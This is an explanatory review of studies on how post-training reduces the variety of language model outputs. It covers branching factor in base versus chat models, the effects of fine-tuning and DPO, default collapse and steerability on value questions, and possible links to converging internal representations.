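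Yang and colleagues compared base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on tasks that included stories, news and exam questions. The base models' branching factor was typically two to five times that of the chat models. The gap was largest at the start of an answer, where in one case the base model had a branching factor of 12 and the chat model had 1.2.

The researchers sampled with top-p at 0.9 and calculated entropy only over the tokens that this setting kept. When one token has at least 90% of the probability, it is the only one kept. A 91/9 split between two tokens therefore counts as a branching factor of 1, although the full distribution gives 1.35. This makes confident models look even less varied than they are.

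A low branching factor also allows many different texts. At 1.2 choices per token, a model has the equivalent of about 80 million equally likely texts of 100 tokens. All of them could tell the same joke in different words, because the branching factor doesn't measure differences in meaning.

In both base and chat models, the branching factor usually fell as the answer grew. A model that writes longer answers can therefore have a lower average even if its branching factor is no lower at any given point. Suppose the branching factor is 3 for the first 50 tokens and 1.5 after that. A 50-token answer averages 3, while a 200-token answer averages 1.8.

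Yang and colleagues controlled for output length when they compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models, which write long explanations before answering. They cut the outputs to the same length before measuring them. The reasoning models had a lower branching factor at every length, so their longer outputs did not fully explain the difference.

Which training stage reduces variety most depends on the model. In story writing, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model by 42.3%, and DPO lowered it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, fine-tuning lowered it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. In a separate set of open checkpoints, fine-tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO then lowered it to 2.17. Preference training can therefore reduce variety more than supervised fine-tuning in some models, although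 fine-tuning usually had the greater effect in the Olmo 3 comparison.

To find out why the branching factor falls within an answer, Yang and colleagues replaced the text a model had written so far with an equally long block of random tokens. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued writing. This happened in both base and chat models, so the decline doesn't require preference training. Because the replacement was the same length, the jump also shows that context length alone doesn't determine how many choices a model has.

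Unexpected information had a similar effect on models working through a task. The branching factor for the next step was higher after a message that part of the plan had failed than after a message that all was going well. The difference was smaller in models with stronger post-training.

Most of this decline probably comes from ordinary prediction. After "Once upon a time, a fisherman named", many names are possible, but once he is called Tom, that name becomes much more likely in the rest of the story. The first few words can also determine what kind of answer follows. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues had the base model Llama 3 70B write an answer, with a small chat model supplying a word whenever the base model gave no next word a high probability. Most of these words came early, and the base model's branching factor dropped towards the level of a chat model.

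They say this supports the idea that post-training steers a model towards narrow paths it already has. That agrees with Fortier and colleagues' finding that "Sure! Happy to help" made base models' metaphors less varied. However, the experiment used the chat model exactly where the base model had the most options, so it directly removed some of the most open choices.

Yang and colleagues also argue that models commit to an answer as they write. They cut a reasoning model's answers at the 25th or 200th token, had it write new endings, and report that accuracy dropped sharply. But if the model samples a new ending from the same probabilities as the original, it should be right as often on average. The drop probably comes from another part of the setup, such as the choice of answers to cut or the sampling settings, so it is weak evidence of commitment.

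### When instructions no longer change the answer

Dierking and colleagues use the term "default collapse" for when a model nearly always takes one side of a question unless told otherwise. Such a model may still give other answers when the context calls for them, an ability they call "in-context steerability". For example, a model that recommends a meat dish by default is steerable if it switches to a vegetable dish when the user says she is vegan.

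The same models, which had been trained towards one side of everyday value questions, were also tested for steerability. Each model answered every multiple-choice question in two separate tests, with instructions to follow one set of values in the first and the opposite set in the second. A question counted as steerable only if the model chose the answer that matched the instructions both times. The models were highly steerable at first, but became much less so as training continued. In both RLHF and DPO, steerability fell further when the KL penalty was weaker.

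To check whether the models still understood the instruction, the researchers also asked them which answer expressed a given set of values. Success on this test fell at about the same rate. Dierking and colleagues conclude that the models had mostly lost the ability to identify the opposing answer, and that refusal to give it played only a small part.

Models could fail both tests simply because they have learned to choose the individualist option in every multiple-choice question, whatever they understand. Some of the models could still argue for the opposing view in their own words after they had stopped choosing it from a list, which suggests that the format explains part of the loss. With more training, though, their free-form answers also became harder to steer.

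The loss was also easy to reverse. The researchers took Llama 3.1 models whose recognition and steerability had fallen almost to zero and fine-tuned them briefly on recognition questions for both sides. Both scores rose above 90% on new questions, while the models mostly kept their one-sided default. The recognition questions were worded much like the steering prompts, so the models may have learned how to respond to this kind of prompt instead of recovering a general understanding.

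These experiments always used training data that favoured one side, so they don't show that commercial chat models have lost steerability. GPT-4o, for example, still gave varied answers when Zhang and colleagues asked for them.

Dierking and colleagues also propose a training objective that lets a developer choose how often a model expresses each view. It adds a penalty for departing from a target mix. The best policy then gives each view a probability proportional to

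$$p_{\text{RLHF}}^{\,1-\alpha} \, q^{\alpha}$$

where $p_{\text{RLHF}}$ is the view's probability under ordinary RLHF, $q$ is its share in the target mix, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1 and increases with the strength of the penalty. If RLHF alone would give a 98/2 split and the target is 50/50, setting $\alpha = 0.5$ gives 87.5/12.5. Within each view, the model keeps the answers that ordinary RLHF would favour. In two preliminary tests on Llama 3 8B, the method moved the mix of views on one question of values closer to its target while rewarding a particular view on another.

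### Whether converging representations cause similar answers

None of these studies traces the sameness of chat answers to converging token representations. Yang and colleagues measure only output probabilities and leave to future work any explanation of the branching factor's decline based on the model's internal activity. Gao and colleagues suggest that their results on averaging could explain why chat models struggle with long inputs, but their experiments cover only embedding models.

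Yang and colleagues' random-token experiment gives some evidence against a simple common cause. The number of plausible next tokens rose with an equally long block of random tokens, but it should have fallen if a longer context reduced variety merely by spreading attention over more tokens. A more complicated link remains possible, since a model's own text is more repetitive than random tokens, and both theory and experiment show the strongest convergence for repetitive text.

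The clearest case of vectors and answers degrading together is Gollapudi and colleagues' retrieval model, where accuracy fell as attention outputs converged. Even there, the answers to different queries did not become uniform.

*Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* comes closer to a shared explanation, because it links repetition within one text to confined hidden states. However, the repetition could be causing the confinement.

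Researchers could test for a common cause by giving the base, fine-tuned and preference-trained versions of one model the same open-ended request after contexts of different lengths. They would measure the distances between the final token vectors for different contexts and how much repeated answers vary within each context. They could then sharpen the model's attention without changing its other parameters. If the vectors moved apart and the answers to different contexts became more distinct, convergence of the vectors would be part of the cause of the sameness. If only the vectors changed, the sameness would have another cause, such as the high probabilities that post-training gives to a few answers.
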